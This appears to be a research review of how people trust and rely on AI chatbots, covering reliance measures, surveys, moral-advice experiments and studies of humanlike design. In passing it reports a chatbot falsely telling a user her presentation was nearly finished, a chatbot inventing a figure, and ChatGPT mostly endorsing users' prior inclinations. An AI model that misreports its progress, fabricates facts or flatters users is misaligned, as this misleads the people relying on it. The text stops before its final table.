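Suppose a man guesses that a restaurant meal contains 600 calories. His assistant estimates 900, and he changes his answer to 800. The weight of advice is (800 − 600) / (900 − 600), or about 0.67, so he moved two-thirds of the way towards the assistant's figure. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it completely. The weight is negative if he moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if he overshoots it. If the assistant's estimate matches his first guess, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

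The weight is 0.67 whether the meal really contains 850 calories or 580. If it contains 850, the advice cut his error from 250 calories to 50. If it contains 580, the advice raised his error from 20 to 220, and he should have kept his original guess.

An average weight can also hide large differences between people. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore separates whether a person uses the advice at all from how far they then move toward it. Participants' prior beliefs strongly affected whether they used the advice but had little effect on how far they moved.

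For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers often count how many times people agree with the AI system or switch to its answer. These counts have the same weakness as the weight of advice, because switching to a wrong answer counts as much as switching to a right one.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Researchers can judge whether reliance is appropriate only if they know which advice was correct. They can then calculate the share of correct advice that the user follows and the share of incorrect advice that the user rejects. Both rates are necessary, because someone who follows all advice scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second.

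Imagine 100 questions, each with two possible answers, on which a user and an assistant disagree. The assistant is right on 60 and the user's own answer is right on the other 40. Three users respond to the advice differently:

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Times the user follows the assistant** | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| **Correct advice followed** | 55 of 60 (92%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
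| **Incorrect advice followed** | 35 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| **Incorrect advice rejected** | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| **Correct final answers** | 60 | 80 | 52 |

User A follows nearly all of the advice. She gets 60 answers right, 55 by following good advice and 5 by rejecting bad advice. She would have done equally well by accepting all 100 answers without reading the questions.

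Users B and C both follow the assistant 60 times, which matches its accuracy. But B mostly follows it when it is right and ends with 80 correct answers, while C chooses at random when to follow it and ends with 52. Calibration therefore requires reliance to match the assistant's reliability from case to case as well as on average. A researcher who recorded only how often people followed the advice would see no difference between B and C, and would rate both above A, although C gets fewer answers right than A.

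A user who cannot tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones should follow it every time, provided that all mistakes are equally harmful. C's strategy does worse than this. The assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, so someone who follows it at random on a proportion *p* of the questions can expect, out of 100, 60*p* correct answers from accepting good advice and 40(1 − *p*) from rejecting bad advice. The total is 40 + 20*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. This reasoning does not apply to the woman on warfarin, because wrongly taking ibuprofen could do her far more harm than wrongly avoiding it.

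*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This comparison separates the losses caused by following advice too often or too seldom from those caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Suppose the 100 questions contain enough clues for an ideal user to spot every wrong answer. She would follow the assistant 60 times and get everything right. If she had to follow it 90 times, as A does, she would accept at least 30 wrong answers and get at most 70 right. So 30 of A's 40 errors come from following too often, and the other 10 from following on the wrong occasions. B and C follow the right number of times, so all of B's 20 errors and C's 48 come from choosing the wrong occasions. With fewer clues, the ideal user would also make mistakes, and it would be unfair to expect a real user to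 avoid them.

Outside this example, people and assistants often agree from the start, and researchers differ on how to count those cases. Suppose the woman with the headache already believes that ibuprofen is safe and the chatbot wrongly tells her the same. The simplest method counts this as overreliance, even if the chatbot had no effect on her decision. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a narrower method in 2023. It measures reliance on AI only when the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, and self-reliance only when the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. About half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this approach. It isolates the effect of the advice more clearly, but it leaves out the woman's case, which is a serious gap because the chatbot's agreement may have stopped her from ringing a pharmacist.

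The experiments also differ from everyday use. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, often online workers paid for small tasks, and 7 used simulated AI systems. Asking participants for an initial answer makes them think about the question first, whereas many chatbot users ask because they have no answer yet. The two rates also require a correct answer to compare with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. For example, researchers can mark a chatbot's advice on ibuprofen right or wrong, but they can't do the same when it advises a woman to leave her job.

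### Records of real conversations

Saved conversations show what people do when nobody has set them a task. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two large collections of conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. The paper divided these responses into three kinds. If an assistant gives Friday as the deadline for an application, the user might ask where it found that (checking), reply that the official notice gives Monday (challenging), or carry on (accepting).

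Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of these answers, but they did not necessarily trust the other 71.3 per cent. A user who confirms a deadline on the agency's website and then asks for help with the form is counted as accepting the answer. So is a user who doubts the answer but has run out of patience. Users may also challenge answers that are correct. The records do not include clicks on sources, later decisions or any test of whether users' doubts were justified.

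The most consequential cases may be missing, because Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user replied to it. If the woman reads that ibuprofen is safe, takes two tablets and closes the app, she does not appear in their figures. The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and who may be unusually careful about what they type.

An AI model sorted the replies. One human reviewer looked at 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and agreed with 89 per cent of the labels. The figure for challenging was 92 per cent. This suggests most of the labels were reasonable, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

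Surveys can capture checking that happens outside the chat. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them daily chatbot users, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. About two-thirds said they double-checked. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, although one would expect people with less trust to check more. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that checking fell in perfect step as trust rose. After Pyae removed five people who gave the same rating to every item, the correlation was −0.12, still too small to distinguish from chance.

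People may check for reasons unrelated to trust, such as habit or a teacher's rules. But this survey measured each attitude and habit with a single question, and imprecise answers tend to hide real relationships, so a weak link between trust and checking could still exist. Most respondents were young students, many in computing or engineering. People who say they double-check also do not always do it.

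### When trust and reliance diverge

Several studies have compared what people think of an adviser with how they act on its advice. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason for this kind of gap. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. Some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but reported using AI more. They worried about seeming stupid to a teaching assistant or being a nuisance, while AI was private and always available. One student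 who called AI "terrible at math" said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

Eight volunteers from one subject cannot show how common this is. The researchers also relied on students' accounts of their habits instead of observing them study. Using an AI tool often is not the same as acting on its answers, since a student might consult it every night and check everything it produces. The study is valuable for its explanation, which is plausible and concerns the alternatives to AI. If embarrassment keeps students away from their teachers, reducing their trust in the AI tool might not send them back.

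Myers and Everett found that people tend to trust human moral advisers more than artificial ones, even when the advice is identical (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*). Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether this lower trust makes AI advice less persuasive (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*).

In their first experiment, 189 people in Britain considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, either selfish or unselfish. ChatGPT had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that the author was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, by 57.6 to 51.1 out of 100. When the advice was unselfish, they also rated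 him as more trustworthy. The advice shifted their judgements by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, but the supposed author made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 490 people, varied the assistant's quality. Participants gave their view of a dilemma and then asked other questions of a chatbot set up to be either useful or useless. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Both versions then gave sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma. Participants trusted the useless version much less, yet its advice changed their answers about as much as the useful version's did.

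This result is a little less striking than it looks, because a single sensible answer may have restored much of the useless chatbot's reputation by the time participants reconsidered the dilemma. They rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 before the final advice, and at about 1 afterwards. The useful version still scored about 30, however, and that gap had no visible effect on persuasion.

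A third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons given in the advice mattered. A recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma was about as persuasive as one with good reasons. Absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points against the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice if it seems good enough, without weighing the reasons for it. This habit would protect users from obviously ridiculous advice, but not from plausible advice that is wrong.

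Nobody in the three experiments had to give up a real $100, and the failure to find a difference between advisers does not prove that their influence was equal. All three experiments used online participants in Britain, but *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which Everett and colleagues cite, found the same pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries.

People can also trust an AI adviser more than a human one without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The final sample, including the human advisers, was 572 people. Participants rated ChatGPT as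 more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, which is a large difference in psychology. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Further tests gave weak to moderate evidence that advice had no effect on donations.

The difference in human advisers probably helps explain why these participants preferred the AI while those in the first British experiment preferred the human. Frederick Shields supposedly had a doctorate in philosophy, whereas the advisers in the lottery study were ordinary participants who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525.

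The content of the advice may explain why greater trust did not change the donations. When advisers suggested a sum, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90, so following either would have led to much the same donation. In 87 per cent of conversations, ChatGPT also endorsed what the participant was already inclined to do, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Someone who trusts an adviser completely has no reason to change her mind if the adviser approves of her plan. Her weight of advice would then be zero or impossible to calculate, even if an objection would have made her reconsider.

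## Which users trust assistants, and in which situations?

Trust in an assistant varies with users' general readiness to trust, how much they know about AI, how much they could lose from a mistake and whether they have anyone else to ask. It also varies with the assistant's record and reputation. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it identifies the people and situations in which trust is higher but rarely proves what raised it.

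### The strongest predictors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, pooled 65 papers on chatbots and voice assistants, with 44,803 participants in all. They calculated the average correlation between trust and seven other factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Social influence** | Other people's views and expectations about using the assistant | 0.45 |
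| **Social presence** | A sense of being in the company of a social being | 0.44 |
| **Performance** | How reliably and how well the assistant works | 0.43 |
| **Usefulness** | Whether it makes work or life more efficient | 0.42 |
| **Perceived risk** | What could go wrong, such as misuse of personal data | −0.34 |
| **Ease of use** | How little effort it takes | 0.32 |
| **Anthropomorphism** | Humanlike features, such as a voice or a face | 0.28 |

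Social influence statistically accounts for about 20 per cent of the differences in trust, and humanlike features for about 8 per cent. These shares are the squares of the correlations. The four highest correlations are too close together to rank, and an assistant's reputation among a user's friends and colleagues predicts trust about as well as its performance does.

These figures do not show that raising any one factor would raise trust. In a typical questionnaire study, the same people rate both the assistant and their trust in it, so liking the assistant could raise both ratings. Trusting an assistant could also make it seem more useful. Results varied widely between studies. For usefulness, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 98 per cent of the variation to real differences between them rather than to chance, so the average of 0.42 may describe few situations.

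Much of what researchers know about trust in machines comes from studies of robots, vehicles and factory automation. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 65 articles, covered chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Characteristics of the user, the system and the context all predicted trust, including some unrelated to how well the system performed. But *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reports that the known factors predicted trust least well for chatbots. Findings about which factors matter therefore seem to apply to conversational systems better than findings about how much they matter.

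Mayer and colleagues' older model of trust between people also applies reasonably well to chatbots. In *When the bot walks the talk* (Lalot and Bertram, 2025), whose main part had 1,001 participants, people who judged a chatbot to have ability and integrity tended to trust it more, much as the model would predict.

All these averages call for caution, for two reasons. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers defined and measured trust inconsistently, so a meta-analysis may combine answers to different questions. The systems have also changed, and attitudes may have shifted since Zhang and colleagues stopped searching for papers in July 2024. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a small, shrinking reluctance to accept AI in place of a human. They measured acceptance,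 which includes both opinions of a system and willingness to use it.

### Personality, knowledge and age

In Lalot and Bertram's study, people who were readier to trust technology in general also tended to trust the chatbot more. This readiness is related to trust in other people but distinct from it. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two in England and weaker ones in Germany and Singapore. Many people therefore trust strangers easily but are wary of machines, or the reverse.

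Everett and colleagues also report that extraverted, open and agreeable people tend to trust AI systems more, although the evidence for each trait often comes from a different kind of system. They single out agreeableness for conversational AI. People who are anxious about close relationships report less trust in AI. Researchers cannot assign personalities at random, so these findings will remain correlations.

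Knowledge of AI is less consistently related to trust. People who consider themselves competent with AI report trusting it more. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 70 per cent of people who had never heard of AI felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 50 per cent of those who had heard a lot. But in the study by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, students who used technology less were more likely to choose AI as a guide. People may feel competent without knowing where a chatbot goes wrong, and those who already like AI have more reason to learn about it. A survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by teaching a randomly chosen half of the participants how chatbots make mistakes.

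Expertise in a subject might lower users' trust in an assistant while raising their use of it. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about warfarin can recognise a wrong answer, so she can use it safely even if she trusts it very little. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed provide little evidence on this, because nearly all of them recruited novices.

Age and gender don't reliably predict how much people trust AI in general. Everett and colleagues describe inconsistent results across studies, and sometimes no effect. For example, women trusted a robot police officer more than men did in one study, while men were more trusting in another study of robots that assist older adults. Saying that men or young people trust AI more would hide such differences between systems.

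### Culture

Average trust differs widely between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries, in which average scores ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Scores were also high in Singapore and Iraq and low in Germany and Japan, with the United States and Canada in between. Some of these gaps may not reflect differences in trust, because people in some countries choose higher numbers on any questionnaire, and samples of students in one country may differ from samples of workers in another.

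Culture may also affect how strongly an assistant's humanlike features are linked to trust. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 in studies from "Eastern" countries, such as China, Japan and India, and 0.18 in studies from "Western" ones, such as the United States, Britain and Australia. *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026), a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots, also found a stronger link in Eastern cultures and a weaker one in more individualist countries.

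The two meta-analyses disagree about where usefulness is more strongly linked to trust. Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger link in the East (0.69, against 0.23 in the West), while Gupta and Chauhan found a stronger one in the West. The categories may be part of the problem, since "Eastern" groups Japan with India. The studies also differ in more than culture. If Chinese researchers mostly studied shopping assistants and American researchers mostly studied health chatbots, a difference between products would look like a cultural one.

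Similar levels of trust can also have different causes. In one experiment that Everett and colleagues describe, Americans and Indians trusted an algorithm about equally. Americans trusted it less if they worried that it would overlook what made them distinctive, while familiarity with the algorithm mattered more to the Indian participants.

### The task and the alternatives

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whom they would choose as a guide in each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations included finding out when the light bulb was invented, wondering whether one is physically attractive and wanting revenge on someone. Overall, students chose adults 35 per cent of the time, AI 28 per cent and peers 25 per cent. They chose AI 74 per cent of the time in a group of nine mostly factual situations, but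 mostly chose people in the social and moral ones.

Before the experiment, these students reported trusting peers more than AI on average, but during it they chose AI slightly more often. A student may trust her friends more in general and still think a chatbot is more likely to give a correct date.

Ramrath and Krämer tested the effect of the task more directly by showing 602 people a video of ChatGPT doing either a task with objective answers or a subjective one. The kind of task indirectly affected viewers' intention to use ChatGPT, through their perceptions of it. Watching a video involves no risk, so the experiment shows more about first impressions than about trust when something is at stake.

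The task also seems to determine which of an assistant's qualities matter most for trust. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, performance correlated with trust at 0.58 for practical uses such as healthcare and finance, but at only 0.29 for uses meant mainly for enjoyment. Humanlike features correlated with trust more strongly for enjoyment (0.35) than for practical uses (0.16). A pleasant voice may therefore increase trust in a companion app more than in a banking assistant.

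People are especially reluctant to let machines make moral decisions, but experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that moral advice from machines can still influence them.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also propose "deferred trust", the idea that people turn to AI because they distrust other people. They trained a statistical model to predict which students would choose AI in three situations where AI was popular. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. But the model predicted individual choices only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was better at identifying which students belonged to the group that chose AI most often, scoring 0.74.

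This evidence comes from 55 students, 45 of them women, so the idea that distrust of human advisers drives people to AI still needs testing. People also avoid human advisers for other reasons, such as embarrassment among the engineering students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed. To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers could show some participants evidence that a human adviser is biased and see whether they switch to AI.

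### What is at stake

In principle, a user should demand more of an assistant when a mistake would be serious. The negative correlation between perceived risk and trust fits this, but distrusting an assistant may also make people see more risk in it.

High stakes do not reliably stop people from acting on advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79 per cent of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on important decisions that were hard to reverse. Two or three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their well-being.

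Unlike risk, pressure and self-interest can increase trust. Everett and colleagues report that people are more likely to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them less attention to spare. This is worrying because a nurse at the end of a night shift, when she is especially likely to miss an error, may also be less inclined to question an answer. People are also less likely to judge an AI's unfair decision immoral if they benefit from it. Someone who wants to keep the better laptop offer may therefore find a chatbot convincing because it tells her she can.

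### Trusting an assistant with emotions

Emotional support is a high-stakes task that people often prefer to leave to humans. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed people in seven Western countries in November 2025 and analysed the answers of 1,343 who had used chatbots to manage stress, process emotions or reflect on their lives. They built a statistical model on the assumption that users' opinions of a chatbot influence how much they trust it and what benefits they see in it, and that trust and perceived benefits influence how often they use it.

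Confidence about privacy had the strongest link with trust. Among people whose other opinions were the same, those one standard deviation higher in confidence about privacy were about half a standard deviation higher in trust. The corresponding difference in trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation for the chatbot's ability to adapt to the user and 0.15 for seeming humanlike. People who saw the chatbot as prejudiced trusted it slightly less. Believing that a chatbot will keep secrets is already close to trusting it, and the answers about privacy and trust overlapped heavily, so the strong link between them is not very surprising.

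The regional results varied among countries that the meta-analyses grouped together as "Western." In Britain and the United States, how humanlike an assistant seemed was clearly linked to how much users trusted it, but there was no detectable link in Spain and Italy.

Privacy also appeared to matter more to women's trust than to men's. This finding needs checking, because the paper lists 660 men and 681 women among its participants but 681 men and 660 women in the comparison. If someone swapped the labels before the analysis, privacy actually appeared to matter more to men's trust.

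Both trust and perceived benefits predicted more frequent use overall. But trust had no detectable link with use among people aged 45 or over, people without a college degree, or people who rated their social status as low, once the model accounted for perceived benefits. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that these users respond to practical advantages, such as support at any hour, rather than to trust. This is plausible, since someone who cannot afford a therapist may talk to a chatbot at night whether or not she trusts it.

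The word "bypass" overstates the evidence. People who trusted the chatbot also tended to see benefits in it, with an estimated correlation of about 0.8, so the two influences are hard to separate statistically. Only 190 people were in the low-status group, and Amat-Lefort and colleagues call the differences by status tentative. Most importantly, the analysis included only people who had already used a chatbot for emotional support. It left out people whose distrust had kept them away, so the survey cannot show that anyone begins without some trust.

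### Why people use assistants they do not trust

In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI, which includes chatbots, though many people use chatbots.

A country's low trust in AI in general was a poor guide to how many survey respondents there had confided in a chatbot. Spain had the lowest average trust in the review of 62 countries, but 49 per cent of the Spanish respondents in a survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues had used a chatbot for emotional support. Only Britain had a higher share, at 59 per cent, while the United States had 32 per cent and France 20 per cent. The survey used an online panel, so its figures are not estimates for whole populations, and the review measured trust in many kinds of AI.

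Use of assistants can grow without trust growing, partly because trust explains only part of the difference between users and non-users. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between trusting an assistant and intending to use it, which accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in intention. The correlation also describes differences between people, not changes over time. If assistants became free and appeared on every phone, use could double among trusting and distrusting people alike while trust stayed the same.

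Using an unreliable assistant can also be sensible. Suppose a chatbot drafts a usable letter 80 per cent of the time, and each good draft saves 20 minutes while each bad one wastes 10. On average, the user gains 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 minutes per letter, even if she never trusts a draft without reading it. The same success rate would be unacceptable for a question about bleeding, where a single mistake could outweigh all the time saved.

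Interviews suggest that some users reason this way. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants, all daily chatbot users, recorded examples of their use in a video diary. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices, and later interviewed 12 of them again.

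The participants most often described gaining agency, meaning a greater ability to shape their own lives. Some finished tasks faster or thought more clearly. Others felt better able to manage their emotions, deal with other people or navigate institutions. One father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism so that he could judge the specialists who offered to help his son.

These gains seemed to matter more to them than errors did. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her in more important ways, including in leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice and got an invented figure. He laughed it off: "Trust can't be broken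 because I never had it in the first place."

Beacock and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that theories of trust based on reliability no longer explain how people use conversational AI. They recruited daily users, so they would have missed people who gave up after a serious error. Rhonda stopped relying on the chatbot for the presentation, though she kept using it for other things. Dagmar, a German lawyer, used chatbots for translation in her practice but knew that their mistakes could be very convincing, so she may not have acted on every answer.

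The contrast between felt agency and trust also depends on the definition of trust. Someone who thinks a chatbot will help her build a better life, despite its mistakes, has something close to trust as Lee and See defined it. She lacks confidence in its accuracy, but accuracy is only one part of performance trust. The interviews do not measure felt agency or trust, so they cannot show statistically that felt agency predicts use better. Google, which makes its own chatbot, funded the research, and most of the team worked there or at the firm that ran the interviews.

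People with unstable lives felt the largest gains from chatbots and tended to use them for more things, including more intimate ones. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She described her chatbot as an adviser and a "big sister", and credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes and leave her partner. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends, used his for paperwork and lesson plans. If a chatbot gave them both bad health advice, Nathan would have more people around him who might notice.

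## Does making an assistant more humanlike raise trust?

Humanlike design usually makes people see an assistant as more human, but in several large experiments it did not make them trust it more. The correlation Zhang and colleagues found between humanlike features and trust does not show whether one causes the other. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to more or less humanlike versions of the same assistant.

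### Why researchers expected an effect

Much of the research starts from the idea of "computers as social actors", which the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *Driving With Agents*, a study of assistants for drivers, people apply social rules to computers without thinking, as if the computers were human. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, add that people do this even when they know they are dealing with a machine. A friendly manner helps a stranger win our trust, so it should help a chatbot too.

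Another reason to expect an effect is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human. Psychologists trace it partly to the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do, and partly to the wish for company. *The mind in the machine* argued that this attribution is what raises trust in technology. It criticised earlier experiments for giving robots a humanlike look without measuring whether people then credited them with humanlike qualities. On this view, a humanlike design can fail to raise trust either because it doesn't make the assistant seem more human or because seeming more human doesn't raise trust.

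Early evidence that humanlikeness supports trust came from *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, especially under greater uncertainty. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, which suggests that behaviour can make up for a machinelike appearance.

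*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a later replication with 60 people, however, found little evidence that trust held up better when the adviser was humanlike. Participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. As the advisers' accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50, then 0, trust declined in different ways for different advisers.

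Another early experiment showed that different measures of trust can give different results. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes how Lee and Nass showed students the opinions of fictional participants, represented by a text box, a stick figure or a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy but conformed most to the text box.

### A test in ten countries

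*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger studies with 3,500 people. All four researchers did the work at Google but tested GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot model from its competitor OpenAI.

In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked with a chatbot for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Almost 68 per cent still rated it "somewhat" or "completely" humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious to some degree.

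Participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 per cent of participants), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent), how fast it replied (23 per cent) and whether it seemed authentic (18 per cent). Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. The rating scale may therefore have prompted people to judge whether the chatbot was conscious when most would not have considered it unasked.

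These percentages are rough. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and two researchers who sorted a sample by hand often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But sorting errors can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 32 per cent and less than 0.5 per cent. Removing a chatbot's name and face would therefore leave the main reason it seems human, which is that it keeps a conversation flowing, as any good chatbot does.

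The second study tested what humanlike design does to trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and varied two things independently:

- **Appearance and delivery.** The more humanlike version had a human emoji and a local first name, such as Alex. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The less humanlike version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, consistent replies.
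- **Sociability.** The more sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The less sociable version stuck mainly to facts and the task.

Each participant encountered one of the four combinations. Humanlike appearance and delivery alone raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Sociability alone raised them by 0.18, and the two together raised them by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. Neither change affected how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed.

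People who used the most humanlike version also sent more messages than people who used the least humanlike one, a small difference of 0.25 standard deviations (*d* = 0.25). The chatbot wrote more in the most humanlike version, which may have encouraged people to reply.

Participants then played the trust game with the chatbot, using 100 points worth real money. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002), and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either.

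The instructions for the trust game may have limited the effect of friendliness. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. This meant participants didn't have to guess its motive, but it also gave them a reason to expect little back, however friendly the chatbot had been.

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's engagement, their stated trust in the chatbot, their willingness to use it again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance but an unsociable manner reduced stated trust, willingness to use it again and the tendency to see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

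That explanation goes well beyond the evidence. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The country analysis also made 108 comparisons (six outcomes for three humanlike versions in six countries), and about five of these would look significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. Japanese participants did not rate the most humanlike version as significantly more human than the least humanlike one, so it is hard to attribute their reaction to a chatbot that seemed too human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory.

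The test was also limited, since participants only typed about food for four minutes. Someone who wants medical advice, or who has talked to the same AI companion every evening for a year, might respond differently to a warm manner.

### Photos, names and wording

People have more to lose when they ask for financial advice. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser's eight versions combined a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#156", and either a machinelike writing style or a humanlike one that was friendly and included small talk.

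Wording had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, raising ratings of humanness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised them by about 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name had almost no effect. None of these features detectably changed cognitive trust, which concerns competence and is close to performance trust, or affective trust, which concerns warmth and goodwill.

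Yet people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that design works indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human, which raises trust and lowers the risk people see in its advice.

The data do not establish that causal chain. The eight versions accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human the adviser seemed. The rest came from other sources, including differences between the participants. Someone who is comfortable with machines may both see them as human and trust them, regardless of the photo on the screen. The same problem affects the correlations that Zhang and colleagues pooled, and it could explain why the link between humanness and trust is clearer in surveys than in experiments.

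However, the experiment does not rule out a small effect. Humanlike wording raised perceived humanness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the 0.59 correlation between perceived humanness and affective trust were entirely causal, the wording would raise affective trust by about 0.18 × 0.59, or 0.10 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would miss an effect that small about half the time.

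### Warmth, empathy and competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that a humanlike manner raised trust. The 115 participants were mostly young adults from the University of Southern California and the surrounding area. Each had 18 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0, two with each of nine versions that were given different instructions, and rated every version.

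The researchers varied warmth and competence for 58 participants, setting each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. A chatbot can display both in its wording, whether or not it feels anything.

The table shows how much the ratings rose, on a seven-point scale, when a quality went from minimal to medium:

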